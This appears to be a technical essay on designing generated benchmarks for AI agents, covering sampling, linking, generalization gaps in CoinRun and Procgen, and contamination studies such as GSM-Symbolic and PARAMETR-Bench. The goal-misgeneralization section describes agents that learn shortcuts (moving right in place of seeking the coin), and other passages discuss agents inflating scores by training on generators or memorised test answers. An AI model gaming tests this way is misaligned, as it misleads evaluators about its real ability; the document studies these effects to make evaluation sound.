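If the evaluators keep their 20 templates and draw 1,000 new seeds, the test's average difficulty will typically shift by less than half a point (√(0.02/1,000)). If they also replace the templates with 20 new ones from the same pool, the test's average difficulty will typically be about 5.5 points away from the pool's average. They can limit or correct such shifts in several ways.

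**Stratified sampling** means sorting templates into groups by difficulty and taking a fixed number from each. According to Foster and Palmer, Lord described this kind of test in 1955 and called the resulting tests "matched forms". If the groups accounted for two-thirds of the variance between templates, the standard error of the 20-template plan would fall from 6.8 to 5.1 points. This works only if the difficulty ratings are accurate for the agents being tested and the mix of easy and hard tasks suits the claim the test is meant to support.

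The mix of difficulties matters because two models can do equally well on easy tasks but perform very differently on hard ones. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. In ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least 0.1 to be spread evenly over the scale. An even spread is a reasonable default when nobody knows which difficulties matter, but the office evaluators should prefer the mix found in real offices.

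Sun and colleagues also looked for gaps, which are ranges of difficulty with no questions. They proved that if a model improves only within a range no wider than the largest gap, in the worst case no number of repeated runs can detect the improvement. This worst case is rather artificial, since a model that gets better at trees with 100 invoices will probably also improve at 80 and 120. A generator can also fill gaps easily if one of its parameters controls difficulty.

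**Linking** measures the difference in difficulty between two versions by using something they share. For AI agents, the simplest link is an old agent run on both versions. Suppose several of last year's agents averaged 60% on the old version and average 52% on the new one. The new version is about 8 points harder for them, so a pass mark of 65% becomes 57%. This assumes that the shift is the same for new agents and at every level of ability. It also requires the old agents to be available unchanged, which companies do not always allow.

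If the old agents are gone, the evaluators can include some of the old tasks in the new version. These linking tasks must stay secret. If new agents have seen them, they will do better on them than on the rest, which will make the rest look harder than it is and lead the evaluators to lower the pass mark too far. A 1993 paper by Mislevy and colleagues, listed in Caveon's *A Comprehensive Bibliography*, covers linking with little or no data, using content specifications, expert opinion and psychological theory instead. For AI agents this method should be a last resort, because expert opinion missed most of the uneven questions in the UK medical study.

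**Item response models** put agents and tasks on one scale, so agents that take different tasks still get comparable scores. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses results from 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks. Its method then gives each new model the questions that are most informative about that model. A question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly is about five times as informative as an equally discriminating one with a 95% chance (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475).

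They tested the method on six other models at different stages of training. With ten questions per benchmark, it predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, it beat random selection while using a fiftieth as many questions.

A fresh instance has no past results, so evaluators of a generated test would have to estimate these values for whole templates. The method would choose a template to suit the agent, and the generator would draw a new instance from it. This assumes that instances of a template are about equally hard, and that one underlying ability explains most of the results. Wang is skeptical of such models, partly because a few questions cannot give a reliable signal when luck plays a large part in each answer. Adaptive selection also gives agents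 different templates, so template effects no longer cancel when evaluators compare the agents. The item response model has to correct for those effects, and any errors in the model carry over into the comparison.

Fitting such models requires results from many agents, and published benchmarks often give only averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish every response and score. The accompanying OpenEval collection has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, although some of its datasets cover only 11 models. For a generated test, evaluators can immediately publish the template label and result of every episode, which is enough for others to recalculate the standard errors. They should withhold the seeds until they have retired the instances generated from them.

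## Separating practice from test when agents can train on the generator

A fresh seed gives an agent a new invoice tree, but the kind of task stays the same. If the generator is public, a developer can use it to train an agent on thousands of other trees. The generators in *Tev* need a median of 30 seconds of processor time per environment and no calls to a language model, so 10,000 environments would take around 100 hours of computing. The agent would never have seen the test tree, but it would have had more practice on invoice trees than any human test-taker could get.

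A company whose invoices look just like the generated ones would benefit from an agent that had trained on the generator. But the agent's score can mislead evaluators who treat it as evidence about record-keeping in general, because practice can raise the score on one generator without improving much else. Evaluators therefore need to find out how far the agent's skill extends beyond the instances it practiced on.

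### The generalization gap

Suppose a developer trains an agent on trees from one set of seeds and tests it on trees from another, with no tree in both sets. If p(s) is the agent's chance of passing the tree from seed s, the generalization gap is:

Gap = average of p(s) over the training seeds − average of p(s) over the test seeds

If an agent passes 82% of 200 trees it practiced on and 70% of 200 unseen trees, the gap is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points. Some of what the agent learned probably works only on the trees it practiced on.

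Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the gap the same way, but with average reward instead of the pass rate. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no training on the test instances. Kirk and colleagues recommend performance on unseen instances as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement, because the gap alone can mislead. An agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets, so its gap is zero. The gap can also be zero if an agent has memorized its practice trees but the test trees happen to be easier.

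To check whether the practice and test trees are equally hard, evaluators can run an agent that has practiced on neither. If it also scores 12 points lower on the test trees, the first agent's gap is not evidence of memorization.

### CoinRun and Procgen

Reinforcement learning researchers used to train and test agents on the same games, which hid this problem. OpenAI built the game CoinRun in 2018 to measure it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) describes the design. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin, the only reward, at the far right without touching any obstacle. The seed determines the whole level, including its length, its obstacles and a difficulty setting from 1 to 3.

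The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it played about 2 million. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so those with fewer levels repeated them more often. The researchers measured success over 10,000 attempts at training levels and 10,000 at unseen ones. They ran the experiment five times with a small neural network and five times with a deeper one, using new training levels each time.

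| Training levels | Small network: practiced | Small network: unseen | Gap | Deeper network: practiced | Deeper network: unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 32.7 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 23.2 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 11.8 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 1.7 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 0.8 | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 |

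With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly every practiced level but only two-thirds of the unseen ones. Training on more levels closed the gap. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, the small network's gap shrank by 31 points, about 21 from better results on unseen levels and the other 10 from worse results on practiced ones.

The gap also cannot replace the test score. In the table, the small network trained on 16,000 levels and the deeper one trained on 4,000 have almost the same gap, but they solve 87.6% and 95.9% of unseen levels, respectively.

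No fixed number of levels is enough for every agent or game. In an experiment with 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved results on unseen levels by covering random parts of the picture with colored blocks during training, and improved them more by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one. In their maze game, the deeper network with an added memory still had a gap of 5.6 points after practicing on 32,000 mazes, but the gap fell below one point at 64,000.

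Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to 16 games, including CoinRun. They called the collection Procgen Benchmark and set a standard protocol for measuring generalization:

| Setting | Training levels per game | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 25 million time steps | The full range of levels |
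| Hard | 500 | 200 million time steps | The full range of levels |

The researchers deliberately kept these training sets small. They chose 500 levels because agents begin to generalize at around that number, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement. In a larger experiment with 100 to 100,000 levels per game, agents with small training sets did much better on the levels they had trained on than on unseen ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Some games had small gaps only because the agents played badly on both sets.

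Another of their experiments imitated an ordinary video game. The agents always met the levels in the same order and restarted from the first after a failure. They became competent at the first several levels of most games and seemed to be making progress. Shuffling the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked elsewhere.

Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) report in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* that about 1,000 training levels closed the gap in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid puzzles, while two Procgen games needed more than 10,000. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of Procgen levels. That is plausible, although the maze game that needed 64,000 levels has very simple rules. The comparison is also loose, because the Procgen results came from Cobbe and colleagues, whose agents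 used a different training method and saw raw pixels, whereas the MiniGrid agents received a list of nearby objects.

Developers can also narrow the gap between practice and test performance by choosing practice levels more carefully. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes a method that replays the levels from which an agent seems to have the most left to learn. It significantly reduced the gap in 7 of the 16 Procgen games compared with choosing levels evenly at random, and in 10 when combined with a method that alters the images. Two agents that practiced on the same 200 levels can therefore have quite different gaps.

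### What random levels leave fixed

In every CoinRun level, the coin is at the far right, so an agent can earn the full reward by learning to go right, without learning anything about coins. Testing on new seeds cannot reveal this, because the coin is at the far right in those levels too.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels and tested them on levels where the coin had been moved to a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent remains capable in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

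In a further test, agents could pass through the wall at the end of the level. Those that reached it kept going right and passed through it all 114 times, so their goal was apparently to move right rather than to reach the wall.

Training on more levels of the same kind does not stop an agent from learning a shortcut. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but a program that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.5%, because a character moving right often runs into the coin by accident. Evaluators who suspect a shortcut should run a program that uses only that shortcut and compare its score with the agent's.

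A small amount of the right variation helps much more. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in only 2% of the training levels, agents became far more likely to seek it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. Other games needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, with the cheese in or near the top right corner. The agents kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

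The misleading feature can also be a ratio. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening the chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need before opening the last chests.

The invoice generator could have a similar flaw. Suppose every unpaid invoice it writes is due in the current year, and every paid one was due earlier. An agent that practices on these trees could learn to add up this year's invoices without checking which are unpaid. It would pass every fresh tree, and its generalization gap would be zero.

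Before testing any agent, evaluators can look for such patterns by generating 1,000 trees and having a program list every feature that predicts whether an invoice is unpaid, such as its date, amount or position in the folder. They can then make test trees in which these features vary independently of payment. If an agent's score drops on those trees, the agent was probably using one of the features as a shortcut.

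### Random variety or controlled factors

Kirk and colleagues argue against benchmarks in which the seed controls everything. Researchers can choose how many seeds to train on, but they cannot test how an agent handles one particular change, such as more enemies or a moved coin, without labeling the generated levels or taking apart the generator's code. Langosco and colleagues, for example, had to modify CoinRun to move the coin, because no seed would have done so.

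The alternative is to let researchers set the important factors directly. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains in two kinds of simulated world. In one kind, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the other, gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Researchers can then test three abilities separately:

- Interpolation: friction of 0.7 and gravity of 1, which lies within the practiced range.
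- Combination: friction of 0.5 and gravity of 0.5, where each value is familiar but the pair is new.
- Extrapolation: friction of 0.2, which is outside anything the agent has practiced.

According to the survey, extrapolation is harder than interpolation, and it is hardest when the new value is a category, such as an unfamiliar kind of object, rather than a number. An agent that has learned only from the training levels can't be expected to handle such a category correctly. Language models are better prepared because they may know spreadsheets well from other training, even if every invoice tree they practiced on contained only text files.

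Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues had argued for random generation before the survey appeared, on the grounds that it supplies breadth. They gave Procgen's generators as much freedom as each game's design allowed, so that an agent has to cope with changes in layout, graphics and object positions all at once. They contrast this with an earlier benchmark based on the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, which had so few training levels that agents struggled to generalize and progress was hard to measure.

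Breadth matters because each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. Ten factors with four values each have more than a million combinations (4¹⁰), too many to choose and test by hand. A random sample can include combinations that nobody thought to try.

Kirk and colleagues accept much of this. They note that generation is often the only good way to get enough variety, and they recommend combining it with control. For example, in MiniHack, a set of dungeon games, researchers specify the parts of a level they care about, and the generator can fill in the rest.

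The combined approach is the most convincing of the three. Random seeds alone would not have exposed the CoinRun shortcut, but a test made only of hand-picked changes would miss problems its designers did not anticipate. In the invoice test, the evaluators could set the file format, folder layout and payment rule, and let the seed determine the names, dates and amounts.

A test set can also cover many combinations of features without including them all. *Tev* describes its environments by 19 features, including the kind of damage in the files and the tools the agent needs. For any two features, every valid pair of values must appear in at least one environment. With ten features of four values each, a few dozen invoice trees could cover every pair. They would expose an agent that fails whenever spreadsheets and part-payments occur together, but could miss a failure that requires three particular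 values at once.

### Language-model agents that practice in generated environments

Developers now train language-model agents in large collections of environments. *Tev* compares its own collection, TEV-Gym, with six others that together contain over 100,000 environments, mostly for short programming and command-line tasks. So an agent may have practiced on something much like the invoice generator, even if the generator itself is private.

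TEV-Gym compares hashes from at least six seeds per generator to keep the environments distinct, but an agent can still learn a method on one seed and use it on another.

The developers also looked for overlap between the 1,170 training prompts and the tasks they planned to use as tests. The test tasks came from ALE-CM, the computing and mathematics part of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, and from versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. No training prompt shared a sequence of eight or more words with any test task. To confirm that the method could detect overlap, they compared two sets of Terminal-Bench tasks with each other and found 156 shared 13-word sequences.

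They also measured vocabulary overlap, dividing the number of distinct words that two prompts share by the number that appear in either. For a typical ALE-CM task, the most similar training prompt scored 0.22 and the most similar other ALE-CM task scored 0.28. The highest score between an ALE-CM task and a training prompt was 0.38, which is above the highest score between two ALE-CM tasks, 0.34. However, with 1,170 training prompts to choose from, a close match is more likely to occur by chance.

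These checks are good evidence that nobody copied the test tasks, but they cannot show that the training tasks require different methods from the test tasks. For example, "Report the total of the unpaid invoices" and "Work out how much customers still owe us" have no words in common, but the same script could solve both.

The distinction matters for TEV-Gym because its developers wrote the generators to cover ALE-CM's seven subject areas. After training, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B solved 5 of the 18 ALE-CM tasks at least once in five attempts, up from 3. This shows that practice helped on new tasks of the kind the developers had targeted.

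Terminal-Bench is better evidence of wider transfer, because the generators did not target it. The developers used the 22 tasks from version 3.0 and the 18 from version 4.0 that a language model had judged at least slightly related to computing and mathematics. The average pass rate rose from 9% to 14% on the first set and from 4% to 10% on the second. Each of these increases is about one more solved task per run. On the 89 tasks of the easier version 2.1, the pass rate rose from 76.4% to 79.4%. All three gains are modest, and the task sets are small.

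### A ladder of holdouts

A holdout is anything that evaluators keep out of an agent's practice and use only in the test. Seeds are the easiest to hold out, but evaluators can also hold out parts of the generator or test the agent on a different generator. The ladder below broadly follows the four depths of variation, with a new generator as the last step.

| What is new in the test | Example in the invoice test | What a high score supports | What the agent may still rely on |
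|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | New names, dates and amounts | The agent has not just memorized the practiced trees | Anything the generator keeps constant |
| Parameter ranges | 300 invoices after practice on 40 to 60 | Its method works on trees larger than those it practiced on | Familiar layouts and formats |
| Structures | Spreadsheets sorted by month after practice on text files sorted by client | It can find and combine records in a layout it has not practiced on | Familiar payment rules |
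| Rules | A new treatment of part-payments | It can read an unfamiliar policy and apply it | The general form of the task |
| Generators | A record-keeping test by another team | Its skill carries over to at least one independent test | Whatever the two generators have in common |

A test should at least use seeds the agent has not trained on. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test of generalization if the agent could train on all the other seeds, but they still want it to be the standard in reinforcement learning because testing on the training levels is worse.

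Changing only the parameter ranges can expose a shortcut, as it did with the keys and chests. Cobbe and colleagues mention a 2018 benchmark by Packer and colleagues that trains agents on one range of settings in six classic environments and tests them on another. Moving the coin in CoinRun changed the structure of the environment, and the agents failed even though they could handle any number of new seeds.

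An independent generator should come from people who have not copied the first one's code or conventions. Two generators by the same team may, for example, both put the policy document in the top folder. Cobbe and colleagues also cite work by Justesen and colleagues, who trained agents on generated levels and tested them on levels designed by people. The agents' performance depended strongly on which generator had produced their training levels.

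The order of the ladder is only approximate. Going from 40 invoices to 4,000 may be harder for an agent than going from text files to spreadsheets, so evaluators should report a separate score for each holdout instead of only the highest step an agent has passed.

A low score on a holdout does not prove that the agent's skill is narrow, because the new trees may be harder for everyone. If evaluators have the same model from before and after its practice, they can compare how much it improved on each holdout. Here are some invented results:

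| Test trees | Before practice | After practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | 50% | 92% | 42 points |
| 300 invoices | 35% | 70% | 35 points |
| Spreadsheets sorted by month | 45% | 58% | 13 points |
| New part-payment rule | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
| Another team's generator | 55% | 57% | 2 points |

This agent learned a method that works on large trees, but little of it carries over to new rules or to the other team's test. Its final scores alone would be misleading, because it scores about the same on spreadsheets as on the other generator, although practice helped much more with the spreadsheets. The generalization gap would not reveal the problem either, since the agent might do equally well on practiced and unseen trees from the original generator.

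The TEV-Gym developers could make this kind of comparison because they started from a public model. When a company releases only the finished agent, evaluators can instead compare it with agents of similar ability that have not practiced on the generator, if they can identify them. This comparison is less reliable because the agents will also differ in other ways.

Formats and rules held out for the test have to stay private. If the evaluators publish the whole generator, developers can practice on them. The evaluators can instead publish a version that leaves them out. Once the held-out formats and rules become known, the evaluators can add them to the public version and write new ones. Unlike new seeds, each new format or rule takes programming and another pilot.

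Testing an agent on hundreds of trees in one new format does not show that it can handle unfamiliar formats in general, just as adding instances does not make up for having too few templates. To support that claim, the evaluators would have to hold out many formats, even if they could include only a few trees of each.

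## Checking whether a high score came from memorized answers

Suppose the evaluators published 100 invoice trees with their answers last year. A new agent passes 90 of them, and the evaluators suspect that it memorized some of the totals during training. They usually can't search the training data because few companies publish it. Instead, they run the agent on fresh trees from the same template, where the old totals don't help. If the agent passes only 80% of the fresh trees, memorization could explain the 10-point difference.

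This calculation resembles the generalization gap, but a developer measuring that gap knows which instances the agent practiced on. The evaluators must infer from the scores whether the agent has seen the published trees, and at least four other things could cause the same difference in scores.

| Rival explanation | Example in the invoice test | How to check or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The agent was lucky on the 100 published trees | Calculate the standard error of the gap |
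| Harder variants | The fresh trees contain more invoices or larger amounts | Run an agent that cannot have seen either set |
| Unfamiliar formatting | A person wrote the published instructions, but the template produces phrases such as "1 invoices" | Generate both sets with the same code |
| Selection | The evaluators published the trees that agents solved most reliably in the pilot | Choose at random which trees to publish |

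The choice of which trees to publish can also hide memorization. If the evaluators had published the trees that agents found hardest, the fresh trees would be easier on average, and an agent that had memorized some of the published totals might score equally well on both sets.

### The GSM-Symbolic study

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, published the best-known comparison of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, in 2024. They randomly picked 100 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that has been public since 2021. They turned each question into a template whose names and numbers can vary, within constraints such as requiring a whole-number answer.

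In one question, a woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total number of toys to 62. The tube must have held 14 balls. In one variant, the numbers are 71, 47, 30 and 238, so the answer is 90.

The researchers generated 50 variants of each of the 100 questions and arranged them into 50 test sets, each with one variant of every question. They tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI. The table shows some of the results.

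| Model | Original 100 questions | Average over the 50 variant sets | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 3.6 points |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 points |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 2.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 points |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 points |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on typical variants, and suggested training contamination as one explanation. Scores also varied from one set of variants to another, although every set required the same reasoning steps. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher.

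Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Memorized answers would produce this pattern, and so would weak arithmetic. A memorized answer is still correct when a character gets a new name, but it is usually wrong when the numbers change.

Two further experiments added text to the questions. The first added one or two clauses to each question, such as a lower price after the 25th minute of a phone call. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one extra clause and to 44.8% with two, while o1-preview stayed above 92% in both cases. The second added a remark that should not affect the answer, for example that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five small kiwis. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1% and o1-preview's to 77.4%.

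From these results, the researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. The evidence for memorized answers comes mainly from the first comparison. The last two experiments provide little, since a model could fail on a longer or more confusing question without ever having seen the original.

### How much spread chance produces

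*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), a critique by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, argues that the spread in scores between sets is unsurprising. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. Its score on a set of 100 questions then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The best and worst scores on 50 such sets typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 18 points, so spreads of 12 to 15 points are somewhat small.

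The standard deviation and range are smaller because the questions are not equally hard and every set uses the same 100 templates. For example, a model that always solves half of the templates and solves each of the others 60% of the time averages 80%. Only the second half adds variation, so the standard deviation falls to √(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 3.5 points, and the expected range falls to about 16 points, which is close to Phi-3.5-mini's results.

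The researchers also saw the spread of scores grow as questions got harder, and took this as a sign that pattern matching was breaking down. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the variance of a pass rate is largest at 50%, so it should grow as scores fall toward that level. This explains why the spread grew, but not the full size of the increase. At Phi-3.5-mini's pass rate of 44.8%, scores on 100 independent questions would have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, but the model's actual standard deviation was 6.3.

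In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that treating answers as weighted coin tosses sets the wrong standard. They imagine a student who can do every grade-school problem and no high-school problem. On a test with ten of each, the student scores 50% every time. Similarly, a model that understood a question should also solve it when only the names change. Gemma2-9b failed some renamed versions of questions that it had solved in the original.

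A model that is right 60% of the time on half of the templates is inconsistent, and the coin-toss calculation describes that inconsistency without explaining it. But the spread in scores isn't enough to tell whether the cause is poor reasoning or arithmetic slips. The spread also has little to do with memorization, because all 50 sets were new.

A model's score on the original questions is also subject to chance, because it comes from a single set of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared this score with the variant scores using a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact. For Gemma2-9b-it, the test measures the 7.9-point gap only against the standard error of the average over 50 variant sets, about 0.4 points (3.0 / √50), so it overstates the gap's statistical significance.

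Ivanova and colleagues compared the two scores with Fisher's exact test, which accounts for chance variation in both. Only four of the 25 models showed a significant difference, and one of them did better on the variants. This test makes it too hard to detect a gap because it treats the questions in the two sets as unrelated, even though they share templates.

A fairer comparison uses the spread between the variant sets. Each variant set, like the original, contains one instance of every template, so the standard deviation of a model's scores across the variant sets shows how much its score on one set typically differs from its average. Gemma2-9b-it's score on the original set is 2.6 standard deviations above its variant average, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The gap is 1.8 standard deviations for o1-preview and about zero for GPT-4o.

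Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether the models as a group did worse on the variants. Since versions of the same model are not independent evidence, they took one model from each of seven families. The decline was just significant when they used the largest model of each family (p = 0.047), but not when they used the smallest (p = 0.078). They call this weak evidence of a decline, and add that harder variants could cause one, as could contamination.

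### Whether the variants were harder

The toy question shows how variants can become harder by accident. The original question has a total of 62 and an answer of 14, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500 and only allows answers from 85 to 200. The template could therefore never produce the original question, and its variants require sums with larger numbers.

To estimate how much larger numbers lower accuracy, Ivanova and colleagues gave two models simple additions of varying length, then used the results to predict how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is equal to most of the model's 5.9-point gap on the whole test. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the predicted difference was less than one point.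 Because these are predictions for one template, they show only that larger numbers could explain much of a gap.

Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic was unlikely to matter much. They extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But if a question takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% on GSM8K to 93.4% on the variants, which would account for about 2 points of this model's 7.9-point gap.

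In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the 21 open models. Their statistical method accounts for the shared templates by giving each template its own difficulty. They resampled the templates 2,000 times to measure uncertainty.

Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. After a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's decline remained significant. But 19 of the 20 scored lower, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, so the lack of significance for most models does not mean that their scores held steady.

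They also confirmed that the variants as a whole contain larger numbers than the original questions. They measured a question's numerical load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in its text. The original question about toys has a load of 5.1 (from 31, 8, 9 and 62), and the variant with 71, 47, 30 and 238 has a load of 7.4. On this variant, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted the total of 238 to get −80, and responded that the problem contained an error.

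When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for numerical load, the decline remained significant in four of the eight models. The table shows all eight. In another experiment, they asked the models to write a short Python program instead of an answer, so that the computer did the arithmetic.

| Model | Original questions | Variants | Still significant after adjusting for larger numbers? | Change from original to variants when Python did the arithmetic |
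|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | Yes | +3.6 points |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | Yes | −2.2 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | Yes | +7.1 points |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | Yes | +3.9 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | No | +2.4 points |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | No | −6.4 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | No | −4.4 points |
| Gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | No | −0.6 points |

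Phi-2 had by far the largest gap between its scores on the original questions and the variants, but the gap disappeared when the model wrote Python programs to do the arithmetic. Its score on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, while its score on the original questions barely changed (63%). If memorized answers had raised the original score, writing programs should have lowered it. Długosz and colleagues therefore attribute Phi-2's gap mainly to weak arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

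These diagnoses are tentative. The eight models were the ones with significant gaps, so their gaps would probably have shrunk somewhat in any second experiment. Asking for a program changes the question's format as well as the arithmetic, and the new format may not trigger a memorized solution. The adjustment for numerical load ignores fractions and decimals and doesn't measure how hard each calculation is.

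The rerun also casts doubt on part of the 2024 data. For five models, the 2024 results table lists the same variant score and standard deviation for the basic version and the version trained to follow instructions. This is probably a copying error, which would explain why Gemma-7b seemed to lose 24 points on the variants and Llama3-8b seemed to gain 14. In the rerun, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points and Llama3-8b lost 7.6. Both are among the four models for which Fisher's test had found a significant difference.

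Other scores also changed in the rerun. Gemma-2-2b solved 46% of the original questions in 2024 but 24% in the rerun, possibly because of different model versions or small differences in the prompts. Evaluators should run the published and fresh questions at the same time with exactly the same setup. Comparing a new score on fresh questions with an old score from someone else's report could produce a gap several times larger than any effect of memorization.

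### A retest with newer models

Długosz and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. In March 2026, independent researchers retested GPT-4o, which had performed best on the variants in 2024, and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They focused mainly on the irrelevant remarks, which had caused the largest declines.

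Apple had not released those questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new remark for each of 1,000 variants, of which 945 were usable. With all of these remarks included, scores fell by about as much as in 2024. But many were not clearly irrelevant. In one, officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total.

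GPT-5.5 then checked all 945 remarks and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. One of these mentioned a discount on purchases of 50 or more items when the buyer was purchasing fewer. On the questions with these 117 remarks, the three models scored at most 2 points lower than without them, which could be chance. Much of the original decline may therefore have come from models reasonably using information that the question writers wanted them to ignore.

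Deciding which remarks are irrelevant is partly a matter of judgment. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the remarks and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36%, although the decline disappeared with either model's selection. The new remarks may also be easier to ignore than Apple's.

The retest undermines the claim that irrelevant remarks expose an inability to reason, at least for these models. It did not test for memorization, because it compared variants with and without a remark but did not include the original questions. The 2024 results for GPT-4o are more informative about memorization because they compare its scores on the original questions and the variants, which were practically equal.

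### Comparing public and private seeds

Most of the difficulties with GSM-Symbolic arise because people wrote the original questions and a program generated the variants. Evaluators who have a generator from the start can avoid this by using the same code and settings to produce two sets of questions, then publishing one and keeping the other secret. A model's scores on the two sets should then differ only by chance unless it has trained on the public one.

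PARAMETR-Bench, a set of generated physics tasks from 2026, is built for this experiment. Each task gives an agent simulated measurements in tables, text files and images. In one task, the agent has to work out the mass of an unknown particle from detector readings, and in another it has to estimate how fast an imaginary universe is expanding. The generator draws the true values at random, so the agent can't answer with a textbook value. A metarubric supplies the grading criteria.

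Most benchmark developers try to keep their tests out of training data. PARAMETR-Bench's developer wants the public set to end up there, and has posted its seeds, data and answers online to make this more likely. Future models will be tested on both this set and a private one. If a model does significantly better on the public seeds, it has probably trained on them. The developer plans to look at the results around mid-2027, when new models will have had time to train on the published files.

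In the May 2026 baseline, four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each attempted four tasks with four public and four private seeds per task, for a total of 16 public and 16 private instances per model. Claude and Gemini scored highest, at roughly 50% to 70%, which leaves room for future models to improve. The baseline omits a fifth model, Qwen, because it exceeded the turn limit and returned empty answers.

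A baseline is useful because even two random sets can differ in difficulty. Suppose models from before the publication average 3 points more on the public seeds, and a later model scores 10 points more on them. The better estimate of the effect of the leak is then 7 points:

Leak effect = (later model's public score − its private score) − (earlier models' public score − their private score)

Subtracting the baseline removes only the differences in difficulty that affect all models equally. A later model may still find a particular instance unusually hard, and the subtraction adds random variation from the earlier runs, so evaluators should average the scores of several baseline models and repeat the runs.

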